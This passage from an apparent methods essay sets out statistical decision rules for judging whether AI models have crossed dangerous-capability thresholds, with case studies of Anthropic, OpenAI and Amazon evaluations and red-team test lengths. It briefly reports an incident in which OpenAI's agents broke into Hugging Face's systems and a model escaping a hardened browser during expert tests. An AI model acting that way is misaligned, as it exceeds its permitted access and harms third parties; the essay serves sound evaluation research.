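The cost-based rule requires as much evidence as the conventional cut-off of 3 to conclude that a model has crossed the threshold, but much more to conclude that it has not. For example, if a model won 15 of 40 comparisons, the result would be "not crossed" under a cut-off of 10 but inconclusive under the cost-based rule.

### Which costs matter

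The two limits depend on different costs. If a false clearance costs 1,000 instead of 100, the lower limit drops from 1% to 0.1% and the Bayes factor needed for clearance rises to 999, but the upper limit stays at 80%. The upper limit depends only on the costs of deferral and a false alarm, which a company can estimate fairly well from its own spending and lost sales. Setting the lower limit requires estimating how much harm a dangerous model would do, which is much harder.

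The calculation above assumes that provisional safeguards prevent the harm while testing continues. If the model is instead available without them, and a tenth of the loss from a false clearance would arise in that time, the expected loss from deferral becomes 1 + 10p and the inconclusive region shrinks to between 1.1% and 27%. Even prior odds correspond to a probability of 50%, which is above this region, so the developer should apply the full safeguards immediately rather than wait without protection.

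Schultzberg and Frånberg describe a more detailed version of this calculation, which adds a loss for each observation to the losses for the two errors. The best policy still uses two cut-offs on the Bayes factor, but sampling now continues until the Bayes factor reaches one of them. The rule is only nearly optimal in the form that product testers commonly use, which tests a hypothesis of no effect against effects in either direction.

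All these rules treat every false clearance as equally bad, but clearing a model far above the threshold is probably worse than clearing one just above it. Some companies that test products account for this by stopping when the expected loss falls below a small tolerance. Schultzberg and Frånberg point out that cut-offs on the Bayes factor are not optimal for this kind of loss. With a flat prior, though, the expected-loss rule adopts about half of the changes that have no effect, because neither version is worse than the other. An evaluator who used such a rule would give almost arbitrary verdicts on models very close to the threshold. This would be reasonable if ability just above the threshold were hardly more dangerous than ability just below it, but not if the threshold marked the point where an attack becomes possible.

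### Who bears the burden of proof

If a result is inconclusive, the developer either applies the safeguards until someone shows they are unnecessary or releases the model as usual until someone shows they are needed. Environmental regulators have argued about the same choice for decades under the name of the precautionary principle. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, distinguishes three versions of the principle.

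The weak version of the precautionary principle, from the 1992 Rio Declaration, is that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. It doesn't assign the burden of proof to anyone. The strong version, from a 1998 conference at Wingspread in Wisconsin, puts that burden on whoever proposes the activity. The super-strong version would prohibit a risky activity until scientific evidence shows that the damage "will not occur".

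Kaivanto notes that the super-strong version, read literally, requires 100% certainty, more than courts demand for a criminal conviction. No finite Bayes factor could meet this standard, so a developer that adopted it could never clear a model. At the other extreme, advocates of "permissionless innovation" would allow new technologies unless someone makes a compelling case that they will cause serious harm. Under this rule, an inconclusive result would always lead to release.

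Kaivanto argues that precaution and innovation are compatible if both sides accept that costs are finite and can be compared. He uses signal detection theory, a method for choosing a cut-off on noisy evidence. In the terms used here, his condition for applying the safeguards is that the Bayes factor for "crossed" exceeds

(P(not crossed) / P(crossed)) × (extra cost of a false alarm / extra cost of a false clearance)

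"Extra" means compared with the correct verdict on the same model. With even prior odds and losses of 5 and 100, the cut-off is 1/20, the same as in the two-action rule. The developer should apply the safeguards unless the data favour "not crossed" by at least 20 to 1. The burden of proof falls on whoever wants to clear the model, because a false clearance is so much worse than applying safeguards unnecessarily.

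How often this causes false alarms depends on the quality of the test. Kaivanto measures quality by d′, the difference between the average scores of the two kinds of model, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. The table uses his formula with the same costs and prior odds of 1 to 1, and assumes that both kinds of model have normally distributed scores with the same standard deviation.

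| d′ | Chance of a false alarm for a model that has not crossed | Chance of a false clearance for a model that has crossed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.4% | 0.02% |
| 2 | 69% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 31% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 11% | 0.3% |

With a d′ of 1, the test is so weak that the developer should apply the safeguards almost regardless of the score. Kaivanto identifies this situation with the weak precautionary principle, since there is no point in waiting for a result that will hardly ever change the decision. If the costs were reversed, the developer should release the model almost regardless of the score. In the "amber-light" zone between these extremes, the test can still change the decision, and Kaivanto recommends waiting and monitoring.

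The table also helps explain why arguments about AI risk can become so polarised. Someone who thinks the tests are worthless is assuming a d′ of 0, and will choose between safeguards and release based only on the prior odds and how bad each error would be. If two such people start with even odds but disagree about which error is worse, they will want opposite policies, and no test result will bring them closer together.

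Another argument for putting the burden on the developer is that it usually controls the tests. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, note that companies could have an incentive to test too little or underreport what they find. A company benefits from a test too weak to detect anything if an inconclusive result leads to release. Requiring safeguards after an inconclusive result instead gives the company a reason to pay for a better test, because only a good one can clear the model.

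### The case against excessive caution

Precautions can themselves cause harm. Kaivanto gives the example of the chemicals that replaced CFCs to protect the ozone layer. Some were toxic to laboratory animals, and some cost many times more than CFCs, which slowed the spread of refrigeration in poorer countries. Similarly, cybersecurity safeguards against attackers can also block people trying to find and repair flaws.

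The harm that strong safeguards cause by obstructing defenders raises the cut-off. Suppose this harm is 20 units, whether or not the model has crossed the threshold. In the two-action example, the total loss from safeguards is then 25 units if they are unnecessary and 20 if they are necessary. The developer should now clear the model when p is below 24%, instead of below 4.8%. A developer who ignored the harm to defenders would impose safeguards on many models for which they do more harm than good.

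The cut-off also depends on which safeguard the developer is considering. If extra monitoring fully prevents a loss of 100 but causes a loss of 0.5 when unnecessary, it is worthwhile at any probability above 0.5%. A long delay that prevents the same loss but causes a loss of 50 when unnecessary is worthwhile only above 33%. A policy that ties every safeguard to one verdict will therefore apply the less disruptive safeguards too late or the more disruptive ones too early. Kaivanto argues that we cannot judge whether precaution is justified without specifying the precaution.

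The more basic objection is that people won't agree on the costs. Kaivanto accepts that interest groups will contest them, and he doesn't think his method works for general-purpose AI models, because nobody can list all the ways people might use them. A capability threshold makes the problem easier by singling out one kind of harm, but estimates of that harm could still differ by a factor of a hundred.

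Even so, a fixed cut-off of 3 or 10 doesn't avoid the disagreement. With even prior odds and only two actions, clearing a model at a Bayes factor of 10 amounts to assuming that a false clearance is at most 10 times as bad as a false alarm. It seems better to state that assumption, so that critics can replace it with their own and still use the same published Bayes factor. Kaivanto suggests that this would make a separate precautionary principle unnecessary.

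### Claude Opus 4

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it explained that its policy required stronger safeguards unless the company had shown that a model was "sufficiently far below" the relevant capability threshold. That threshold was an earlier version of the one for helping people with basic technical backgrounds to obtain or use weapons.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the company had judged its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to be far enough below the threshold, but expected a later one to approach or cross it soon. It therefore decided to prepare the stronger safeguards for its next most advanced model, whether or not they proved necessary. Claude Opus 4 then did clearly better on some of the weapons-related tests, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from anything they had tested before. Anthropic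 could not rule out that the model needed the safeguards, so it released the model with them and continued the evaluation.

This was a deferral with provisional safeguards, which included classifiers that monitored the model's inputs and outputs, initially only for help with biological weapons, and more than 100 security controls to protect the model from theft. Anthropic reserved the right to remove the safeguards if it later found that the model had not crossed the threshold. It expected the classifiers to block some legitimate requests and to add moderate computing costs. Preparing in advance probably made the loss from deferral much smaller, since the company could release the model on schedule. In the three-action rule, halving that loss widens the inconclusive region from 1–80% to 0.5–90%.

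Ho and Berg reviewed the evidence a few weeks later, as part of a study of eight AI companies. They concluded that existing evaluations did not provide strong evidence that language models could help amateurs make biological weapons. But they considered Anthropic's precaution "largely justified", because the tests were too limited to rule out the danger. Good scores on multiple-choice questions, for example, are weak evidence that someone could do the laboratory work.

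They also found a cut-off that might have been impossible to reach. In one of Anthropic's trials, people with only the internet scored 25%, and the cut-off for significant additional risk was apparently a fivefold uplift, which would require a score of 125%. Anthropic did not state the highest possible score, so a reader can't tell whether any result could have reached the cut-off.

### GPT-6 Astra

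In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capabilities, so it paused internal work with the model unless the work met stricter security requirements. It also began monitoring all of the model's agentic uses for risky actions, including during training, and planned tests with government agencies and outside safety organisations.

On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary and gave it as one of two reasons for strengthening safeguards throughout training. The other was an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also paused some frontier training for two weeks after that incident, so the pause doesn't show how the company would respond to an inconclusive result alone.

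In September, OpenAI concluded from both benchmarks and expert tests that Astra had crossed the threshold. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark that asks for attacks based on known software flaws. Because it might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed ones. Astra did much better on this test than the previous model, and used two previously unknown flaws while doing so. In separate tests led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

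OpenAI's threshold refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", but the expert tests OpenAI described covered one browser and one operating system. The company did not say how many successes would have been enough. A rule that weighs the consequences of wrong verdicts could still justify this one, since in the earlier example a developer needs to be only 80% sure of a crossing. An outsider can't tell whether OpenAI reasoned this way or considered the evidence practically conclusive.

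OpenAI released the model two days later with stronger protections, alongside its *Safety overview* (2026). Initially, only a small group of testers could use the most advanced cyber capabilities. OpenAI acknowledged that the safeguards would create more friction than it ultimately wanted and could interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security. The argument against excessive caution is based on these drawbacks, although here OpenAI had concluded that the model really had crossed the threshold.

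### When a deferral should end

More testing settled the question for Astra within a month. Settling it may take much longer for biological weapons, because the decisive experiments are slow or unethical. Anthropic was still unsure whether Claude Opus 4.7 had crossed the company's lower weapons threshold.

In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but added a caveat about how confidently it could rule out a crossing. If "not crossed" means that a crossing has been ruled out, a serious doubt should have made the result inconclusive. If it means only that a crossing is unlikely, the verdict could be right, but Anthropic would need to say how unlikely.

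A long deferral can also cause a greater loss than the error it is meant to avoid. If each additional round of testing adds a loss of 1 and a false alarm causes a loss of 5, five rounds without a verdict cause as much loss as a false alarm. The developer could avoid this by registering a final date, after which it treats an inconclusive result as a crossing. Treating it as a clearance would reward developers for running inconclusive tests.

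## Rules based on confidence intervals, margins and significance tests

Evaluators can also reach one of the three verdicts without a Bayes factor, usually by using a significance test or a confidence interval, with or without a margin around the threshold. We can compare these methods using the earlier constructed example, in which a model wins 26 of 40 comparisons with experts, the threshold is a win probability of 0.5, and the margin is 0.1.

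### The threshold on its own

In a significance test, the verdict is "crossed" if the p-value against a win probability of 0.5 is below 0.05. A second test in the other direction can give the verdict "not crossed". If neither test is significant, the result is inconclusive. For 26 wins, the p-value is 0.040, so the verdict is "crossed".

Under a confidence interval rule, the verdict is "crossed" if the whole 95% interval is above 0.5, "not crossed" if all of it is below 0.5, and "inconclusive" if it includes 0.5. For 26 wins, the exact method gives an interval of 0.48 to 0.79, so the verdict is inconclusive.

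The interval rule is stricter than the one-sided test, although both seem to use a 5% standard. A two-sided 95% interval leaves out 2.5% at each end, so it excludes 0.5 only if the one-sided p-value is below 0.025. A 90% interval would match the one-sided test at 5%, and it runs from 0.51 to 0.77, which just excludes 0.5.

Drug regulators have settled on the stricter version. The draft of the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) recommends two-sided 95% intervals, which limit the chance of each kind of false conclusion to 2.5%. *Empirical Consequences of Current Recommendations for the Design and Interpretation of Noninferiority Trials* re-examined published trials and found five comparisons in which switching from a laxer standard to a two-sided 95% interval changed the conclusion. In a trial of antibiotics against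 surgery for appendicitis, a one-sided interval had hidden a difference of 27 percentage points in favour of surgery. An evaluator should therefore publish both ends of the interval, even if the verdict depends on only one.

The method of calculating the interval can also decide the verdict. The simplest formula takes the observed share of wins and adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors:

0.65 ± 1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35 / 40)

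The formula gives an interval of 0.502 to 0.798, which excludes 0.5, so the verdict changes to "crossed". But the formula relies on the normal approximation, which Bowyer and colleagues advise against in small evaluations, so the exact interval is safer here. The European Medicines Agency wants researchers to specify the method before the trial, because someone choosing it afterwards could pick whichever method gives the conclusion they want.

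### Non-inferiority and equivalence

Drug companies often want to show that a new drug is at most slightly worse than an existing one. In a non-inferiority test, they choose a margin, and the drug passes if the whole interval for the difference between the drugs lies above minus the margin. A developer who wants to clear an AI model can reverse this and try to show that the model is at most slightly better than the experts:

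- The verdict is "not crossed" if the upper end of the 95% interval is below 0.6, the threshold plus the margin.
- It is "crossed" if the lower end is above 0.5.
- It is "inconclusive" if neither is true.

The interval for 26 wins extends beyond both limits, so the result is inconclusive. In a larger test, both definite verdicts could apply at once. If a model wins 330 of 600 comparisons, the interval is 0.51 to 0.59, which puts the model above expert level but within the margin. The developer has to decide in advance which verdict takes priority. If the policy tolerates models slightly above expert level, "not crossed" should take priority.

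An equivalence test checks whether a value lies between two limits. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains the most common version, which consists of two one-sided tests. Here, the first test's null hypothesis is that the win probability is 0.4 or less, and the second's is that it is 0.6 or more. If the evaluator can reject both at the 5% level, they can treat the model as practically equal to the experts. Rejecting both is the same as finding that the 90% interval lies entirely between 0.4 and 0.6. With 26 wins, the evaluator can reject the first hypothesis (p = 0.001) but not the second (p = 0.79).

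A failed equivalence test does not show that the model is far above expert level. Nor does adding a significant difference from 0.5, because the true value could still be 0.52. Isager and Fitzgerald (2024), in *Three-Sided Testing to Establish Practical Significance*, solve this problem by testing for a large difference in each direction as well as for equivalence. Applied to this example, their rule has four outcomes:

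| Outcome | Condition |
|---|---|
| Clearly better than experts | 95% interval entirely above 0.6 |
| Practically equal to experts | 90% interval entirely between 0.4 and 0.6 |
| Clearly worse than experts | 95% interval entirely below 0.4 |
| Inconclusive | None of these |

The first outcome corresponds to "crossed" and the third to "not crossed". Whether a model that is practically equal to the experts has crossed the threshold depends on the policy. If the developer fears a model that can replace an expert, equality should count as a crossing.

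Isager and Fitzgerald use the wider 95% interval for the two claims of a large difference because a model that is really equal to the experts could trigger either one by mistake. Their test for equality is less strict, with a 5% error rate. This is reasonable in most research, but a developer who clears models on a finding of equality would want the stricter standard for that finding, since a false clearance is usually the worse error. Such a developer could use the 95% interval for equality too, as the European Medicines Agency recommends.

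With only 40 comparisons, the model can't be shown to be practically equal to the experts at all. Ruling out 0.6 requires 18 wins or fewer, and ruling out 0.4 requires 22 or more. An evenly split result would be enough only with about 75 comparisons. For an 80% chance of showing equality when the model really is equal, Lakens's power formula, adapted to a single win probability, gives

(1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.25 / 0.1² ≈ 214 comparisons

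### Where the margin comes from

When neither theory nor costs suggest a margin, Lakens proposes using the smallest effect that the researcher has the resources to detect. With 40 comparisons, the margin would be about 0.23, so a model that beat experts on 70% of tasks would count as practically equal to them.

The psychologist John Kruschke objects to this approach in *Rejecting or Accepting Parameter Values in Bayesian Estimation* (2018), arguing that the margin should depend on practical consequences, which don't change with the sample size. The European Medicines Agency takes a similar position. If no feasible trial can rule out a meaningful difference, it wants researchers to say so rather than choose a margin because they can achieve it. This seems right for capability thresholds too. Lakens's proposal is a fallback for research where nobody knows what size of effect matters, whereas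 a developer sets a threshold because crossing it is supposed to matter.

### Kruschke's rule

Kruschke also compares an interval with a range around a reference value, but his interval comes from the posterior distribution. This interval, the 95% highest density interval, contains 95% of the posterior probability, and every value inside it has a higher probability density than any value outside. The range, called the region of practical equivalence, contains the values close enough to the reference value for practical purposes.

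The evaluator rejects the reference value if the interval lies entirely outside the region, accepts it for practical purposes if the interval lies entirely inside, and withholds judgement if the two partly overlap. For a threshold of 0.5 with a region of 0.4 to 0.6, an interval entirely above 0.6 means "crossed" and one entirely below 0.4 means "not crossed". As with three-sided testing, the developer has to decide in advance what an interval inside the region means.

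With a flat prior, 26 wins out of 40 give a highest density interval of 0.499 to 0.783. Part of this interval lies inside the region, so the result is inconclusive.

Kruschke's rule and a significance test can disagree when there are many comparisons. If a model wins 5,250 of 10,000, a significance test gives overwhelming evidence that its win rate is above 0.5. But the highest density interval, about 0.515 to 0.535, lies entirely inside the region of practical equivalence, so by Kruschke's rule the model is practically equal to the experts. With enough data, a significance test will return "crossed" for any model above the threshold, however small the difference, while Kruschke's rule will do so only if the difference exceeds the margin.

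Etz, Chávez De la Peña and colleagues object in *The HDI+ROPE decision rule is logically incoherent but we can fix it* (2024) that the rule can contradict itself, because the highest density interval depends on the scale of measurement. Suppose the model had won 27 of 40 comparisons and, for simplicity, that the region contained only the threshold, 0.5. The highest density interval for the win probability is 0.52 to 0.80, which excludes the threshold. The evaluator could equally well use the odds of winning, but the interval for the odds is 0.93 to 3.65, which includes even odds. The verdict therefore changes from "crossed" to "inconclusive", although the data and the prior are the same.

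An evaluator can avoid this by using an interval that leaves out 2.5% of the posterior probability at each end. When the scale changes, the ends of this interval move with the threshold, so the verdict stays the same.

An evaluator can also calculate a Bayes factor for the region. Liao, Midya and Berg (2019), in *Connecting Bayes factor and the Region of Practical Equivalence (ROPE)*, formally connect the Bayes factor with the ROPE approach, but the two can still give results that look quite different. With 26 wins, the probability that the model's win probability is between 0.4 and 0.6 rises from 20% under the flat prior to 27%. The Bayes factor is about 1.5 in favour of the region, even though the win probability is still much more likely to be outside it. An evaluator who wants to know where the win probability probably lies needs the posterior as well as the Bayes factor.

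### The verdicts side by side

The table compares these rules with the two Bayes factors derived earlier, using a cut-off of 10 for both. The last two columns show how many wins out of 40 each definite verdict requires.

| Rule | Result for 26 wins | Verdict | "Not crossed" | "Crossed" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided tests at 5% | p = 0.040 | Crossed | 14 or fewer | 26 or more |
| 95% interval against 0.5 | 0.48 to 0.79 | Inconclusive | 13 or fewer | 27 or more |
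| Non-inferiority, clearing below 0.6 | 0.48 to 0.79 | Inconclusive | 17 or fewer | 27 or more |
| Three-sided test, 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.48 to 0.79 | Inconclusive | 9 or fewer | 31 or more |
| Kruschke's rule, 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.499 to 0.783 | Inconclusive | 10 or fewer | 30 or more |
| Bayes factor, above against below | 33 | Crossed | 15 or fewer | 25 or more |
| Bayes factor, above against exactly 0.5 | 2.2 | Inconclusive | 16 or fewer | 29 or more |

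The p-value of 0.040 and the Bayes factor of 33 are closely related, although they look like very different amounts of evidence. With a flat prior, the posterior probability that the model is below the threshold is 3.0%, which is exactly the average of the p-values for 26 or more wins (4.0%) and 27 or more (1.9%). The Bayes factor expresses the same probability as odds of about 97 to 3. The two rules differ in their cut-offs. A Bayes factor of 10 corresponds to a 9% probability that the model is below the threshold, so this rule is a little easier to satisfy than a test at 5%. With a cut-off of 20, the Bayes factor rule would require 26 wins, as the test does.

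The three-sided test and Kruschke's rule require many more wins because they give the verdict "crossed" only if the results clearly show that the model is above 0.6. A win rate of 65% in 40 comparisons is too close to 0.6 to show this. The posterior probability that the model is above 0.6, calculated earlier, is only 73%. Kruschke's rule requires one win fewer than the three-sided test because its interval is slightly narrower.

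The non-inferiority rule clears a model with as many as 17 wins because it only has to rule out win probabilities of 0.6 or more. That margin reflects a developer's decision to tolerate models slightly above the threshold. The last Bayes factor is small because a model with a win probability of exactly 0.5 could plausibly win 26 times.

If nobody registers the rule in advance, someone could choose the one-sided test to report a crossing or the 95% interval to avoid reporting one.

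Most of these rules, like the conventional cut-offs for Bayes factors, require equally strong evidence for "crossed" and "not crossed". An evaluator who wants stronger evidence to clear a model than to report a crossing can use a different confidence level for each verdict. Requiring 99% confidence to clear a model and 80% to report a crossing gives "not crossed" for 12 wins or fewer and "crossed" for 24 or more. The rule based on costs in the earlier example had nearly the same limits, 12 and 23.

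### A rule in use: Amazon's uplift study

Amazon and Nemesys Insights used a rule with both a significance test and a margin in the study by Gupta and colleagues, published in July 2026. They invited more than 7,000 people. More than 2,000 registered and 527 took part, each in one domain. Some participants planned with internet search and revised their plans with the model the next day, while others used only search or only the model.

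At least two technical and two operational experts graded each plan blind, and facilitators removed remarks that would have revealed the model's help. If two experts' grades differed by three or more points on an 11-point scale, or by 30 or more percentage points on a probability estimate, another expert graded the plan. The researchers then averaged the grades for each measure.

The rule described earlier requires at least one measure to improve significantly after a Bonferroni correction, and by at least 10% of its range, in both new and revised plans. On a scale from 0 to 10, that means at least one point. The study used the rank-sum test for new plans and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for revised ones, which compares each revised plan with the same participant's original and ranks the changes by size.

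The results differed by domain:

| Domain | Search, then model | Search only | Model only | Material uplift | Conversations rated expert level or better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 45 | 47 | 45 | No | 69% |
| Biological | 45 | 45 | 49 | No | 19% |
| Radiological | 43 | 42 | 35 | Yes | 68% |
| Nuclear | 45 | 44 | 46 | No | 26% |

The share of expert-level conversations exceeded the study's separate 10% threshold in all four domains, but the plans showed material uplift only in the radiological domain. In the chemical domain, the model improved some operational aspects of revised plans but not their technical quality. The experts' estimates of the plans' chances of success exceeded both of the study's benchmarks in the radiological domain, one in the chemical domain, and neither in the other two.

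The published figures contain two inconsistencies. The group sizes in the table add up to 531, not 527. A note to the results gives 70% as the threshold for the plans' chances of success, but the text uses separate thresholds for each domain and applies the 70% to how often the model gave interactive technical instruction. Neither inconsistency changes which domain showed material uplift.

### What the rule can miss

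Requiring both comparisons to succeed guards against a flaw in the design. Only the group that revised its plans had a second session, and those four extra hours might have improved the plans even without the model. A significant improvement after revision is therefore weak evidence of uplift unless the model also helps people who use it from the start.

However, the same requirement can cause evaluators to miss a real danger. In at least one domain, the two comparisons showed significant changes in opposite directions. If a model greatly improves new plans but makes revised ones worse, it does not provide material uplift under the rule, even though an attacker could use it to write a new plan from the start.

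The rule also makes false alarms much less likely than missed uplift. Suppose, for illustration, that there are ten measures, so the Bonferroni correction lowers the significance level for each from 5% to 0.5%. If neither the model nor the extra time had any effect, the chance that both comparisons would be significant on the same measure is at most 10 × 0.005², or 0.025%. But if a plan made with the model has a 60% chance of outscoring one made with search, the first comparison, with 45 people in each group, would detect this on a given measure only about 11% of the time. Having ten measures raises the rule's overall chance of detecting uplift, but requiring the second comparison to be significant as well lowers it.

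Using Holm's method instead of Bonferroni would help a little. It compares the smallest of ten p-values with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. It limits false alarms as strictly as Bonferroni and never detects fewer effects. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) applied both methods to 13 tests of whether a verification step improved language models' answers. After further runs, the improvement for GPT-5.5 had a p-value of 0.008, which passed Holm's method but not Bonferroni. The paper described this result as suggestive rather than confirmed.

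Amazon's rule has no such intermediate verdict. A domain either shows material uplift or doesn't, so a non-significant result counts as "no material uplift" even if the trial was too small to detect it. A smaller trial would therefore be easier to pass, and so would a smaller retest after the developer had added safeguards. Treating a non-significant result as proof of no effect is a common mistake. Lakens found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and almost all of them relied on a non-significant result. Amazon was more cautious than its rule, because it also added safeguards where results approached the threshold.

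A two-verdict rule can return "no material uplift" even when the data are compatible with an uplift of twice the required margin. Suppose plans are scored from 0 to 10 with a standard deviation of 2.5, there are 45 people in each group, and plans made with the model score 1.2 points higher on average. This difference exceeds the required margin of one point, but it would have to be about 1.5 points to be significant after correction for ten measures. The verdict would therefore be "no material uplift", although the uncorrected 95% interval runs from 0.2 to 2.2 points.

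Under a rule with three verdicts, the evaluator would report this result as inconclusive. Clearing the model on this measure would require the whole interval to be below one point. With 45 people per group, the evaluator could not clear the model even if the observed difference were exactly zero, because the interval would extend to 1.05 points. An 80% chance of clearing a model that provided no uplift would require about 100 people per group, roughly twice as many as Amazon had in each domain.

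## Concluding that a capability is absent

Many tests of dangerous abilities involve difficult tasks, such as building a working attack on a hardened system, and the model fails nearly every time. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes test results as a lower bound on ability. One success proves that the model can do the task, but a model that failed every attempt might have succeeded on the next one.

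An evaluator who sees only failures can show that a model's success rate is probably below some value, but can't prove that it is zero. The developer has to decide which value matters. Even a rate of 1% can matter, because someone who can make 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success.

### The rule of three

If a model succeeds on a share p of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it fails all n of them is

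(1 − p)^n

With 95% confidence, the evaluator can exclude every rate for which this chance is below 5%. Setting it equal to 5% and solving for p gives the exact upper limit on the success rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For small rates, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper limit is roughly −ln(0.05)/n. Since −ln(0.05) is very close to 3, this gives the rule of three, an upper limit of about 3/n after n failures and no successes. For 20 failures, the rule gives 15% and the exact formula gives 14%.

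To rule out a success rate of 1% or higher with 95% confidence, an evaluator needs to see the model fail 299 times in a row, because ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) = 298.1. For 99% confidence, the 3 in the rule of three becomes 4.6, and the evaluator needs 459 consecutive failures.

Drug researchers use the same rule for side effects that no patient in a trial had. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule can suggest frequencies higher than the real ones. This happens because 3/n is an upper limit, not an estimate. Even a model that could never succeed would get a limit of 14% after 20 attempts.

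*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects, how many patients they studied, and for how long. An AI evaluator should similarly ask whether the grader would have recognised a success, and whether the model had enough attempts, time and tools to produce one.

A few successes don't prevent the evaluator from excluding a rate, but they make the test longer:

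| Successes | Attempts needed to exclude a 1% rate with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 3 | 773 |

The evaluator has to choose a row before testing begins. Suppose someone plans 299 attempts but extends the test to 473 if one of them succeeds. A model with a true success rate of 1% then has two chances to pass, and the probability of wrongly clearing it rises from 5% to 7.6%.

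Requiring zero successes also makes it hard to clear models whose true success rate is below the threshold. A model with a true rate of 0.5%, half the threshold, has only a 22% chance of failing 299 times in a row. To clear such a model 80% of the time, the evaluator needs roughly 1,940 attempts and a rule that allows up to 12 successes.

### The Bayes factor for 299 failures

The Bayes factor for the same 299 failures could be 4.5 or 1,900, depending on the hypotheses. The smaller figure compares two exact rates, 0.5% and 1%:

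(0.995 / 0.99)^299 = 4.5

The larger Bayes factor compares "below 1%" with "above 1%" under a flat prior. After 299 failures, the posterior probability that the rate is above 1% is 0.99^300, or 4.9%, so the posterior odds are about 19.4 to 1 in favour of "below". The prior odds were 99 to 1 against "below", because only a hundredth of the range from 0% to 100% lies below 1%. The Bayes factor is the posterior odds divided by the prior odds, which is 19.4 × 99, or about 1,900.

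As in the earlier comparisons with experts, most of this factor comes from ruling out extreme rates, in this case rates like 30% or 70%. The next table keeps the prior for "below" flat between 0% and 1% and changes only which higher rates the evaluator considers possible.

| Rates considered possible under "above" | Bayes factor for "below 1%" |
|---|---|
| 1% to 100% | 1,900 |
| 1% to 5% | 78 |
| 1% to 2% | 20 |
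| Only 1% | 6.4 |

A decision-maker needs the posterior odds, but neither easy way of getting them from the flat prior works well. Combining the factor of 1,900 with even prior odds gives a 99.95% probability that the rate is below 1%. That is right only for someone who thinks a rate above 1% is as likely to be near 90% as near 2%. Using the posterior odds of 19 means assuming that, before the test, the rate had a 99% chance of being above 1%, which is a strange assumption about an ability that earlier models lacked.

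The factor of 4.5 is the safest choice for clearing a model because it is the smallest possible Bayes factor for "0.5% or less" against "1% or more", however the evaluator spreads the prior within each hypothesis. A run of failures becomes less probable as the success rate rises. The 299 failures are therefore least probable under the first hypothesis when the rate is exactly 0.5%, and most probable under the second when it is exactly 1%.

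The decision-maker can multiply the likelihood ratio by their own prior odds. With prior odds of 1 to 1, the probability that the rate is 0.5% or less is 82%, which isn't enough if a false clearance is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. Clearing the model would then require posterior odds of 20 to 1, which takes 595 failures in a row with the same prior. This calculation leaves out rates between 0.5% and 1%. That range serves as the margin, so the developer must be willing to accept either verdict for a model within it.

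### How much a clean record can show

Bandana Kaur's *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* calculates this kind of Bayes factor for tests that try to provoke harmful outputs. Kaur defines an "evidential ceiling", the largest factor by which one result can change the odds between acceptable and elevated risk on a fixed testing budget. For a test with a fixed set of prompts, the strongest evidence of safety is a result with no harmful outputs.

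The next table gives the number of independent trials needed when none of them produces harmful output. Each column is a rate of harmful output that counts as elevated risk. In the rows for Bayes factors, the acceptable rate is half the elevated rate.

| Aim | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes factor of 2 for the lower rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| False clearance below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
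| Bayes factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Bayes factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Each time the rate falls tenfold, the test has to be about ten times as long. Kaur compared the required lengths with those of eight public test sets, which have between 250 and 2,100 items. Seven are long enough to keep false clearances below 5% when the rate is 1%, but none is long enough when the rate is 0.1%. A model that produces harmful output 0.1% of the time would have a 59% chance of producing none on AdvBench, a common set of 520 prompts.

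With 100,000 trials, a clean record can't double the odds that the model is safe if the elevated rate is below about 0.0014%. Kaur argues that if a particular kind of weapons risk is that rare, developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for other evidence, but doesn't claim that any kind is.

This limit matters less for many capability thresholds than for rare harmful outputs. A developer who wants to know whether a model beats experts half the time needs to distinguish between rates in the tens of percent, which takes a few hundred comparisons. The limit becomes serious when a single success among thousands of attempts could do great damage.

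It also helps explain how to interpret a single success, such as one harmful output in 520 trials. If the choice is between rates of 0.5% and 1%, the data still favour 0.5% by 6.8 to 1, because a model at 1% would usually produce about five harmful outputs. If the choice is between 0.05% and 0.1%, the same result favours the higher rate by 1.5 to 1. Kaur describes a clean record as stronger evidence than a single harmful output at the 1% rate. That is true, but both results favour the lower rate in that case, so the comparison is less reassuring than it sounds. If the threshold is whether a model can do something at all, one reproducible success is enough to cross it.

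### Testing the test on a reference model

All these calculations assume that a model with the capability would sometimes show it in the test. A broken tool or a poor prompt could make a capable model fail every time. Kaur therefore wants evaluators to run a positive control, which means using the same procedure on a model known to have the capability. According to the paper, laboratories often build such models, but almost none report how often the test detects the capability in them.

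Let q₁ be the chance that one trial detects the capability in a model that has it, and q₀ the chance that it gives the same result for a model that counts as acceptable. After n failed trials, the Bayes factor in favour of "acceptable" is

((1 − q₀) / (1 − q₁))^n

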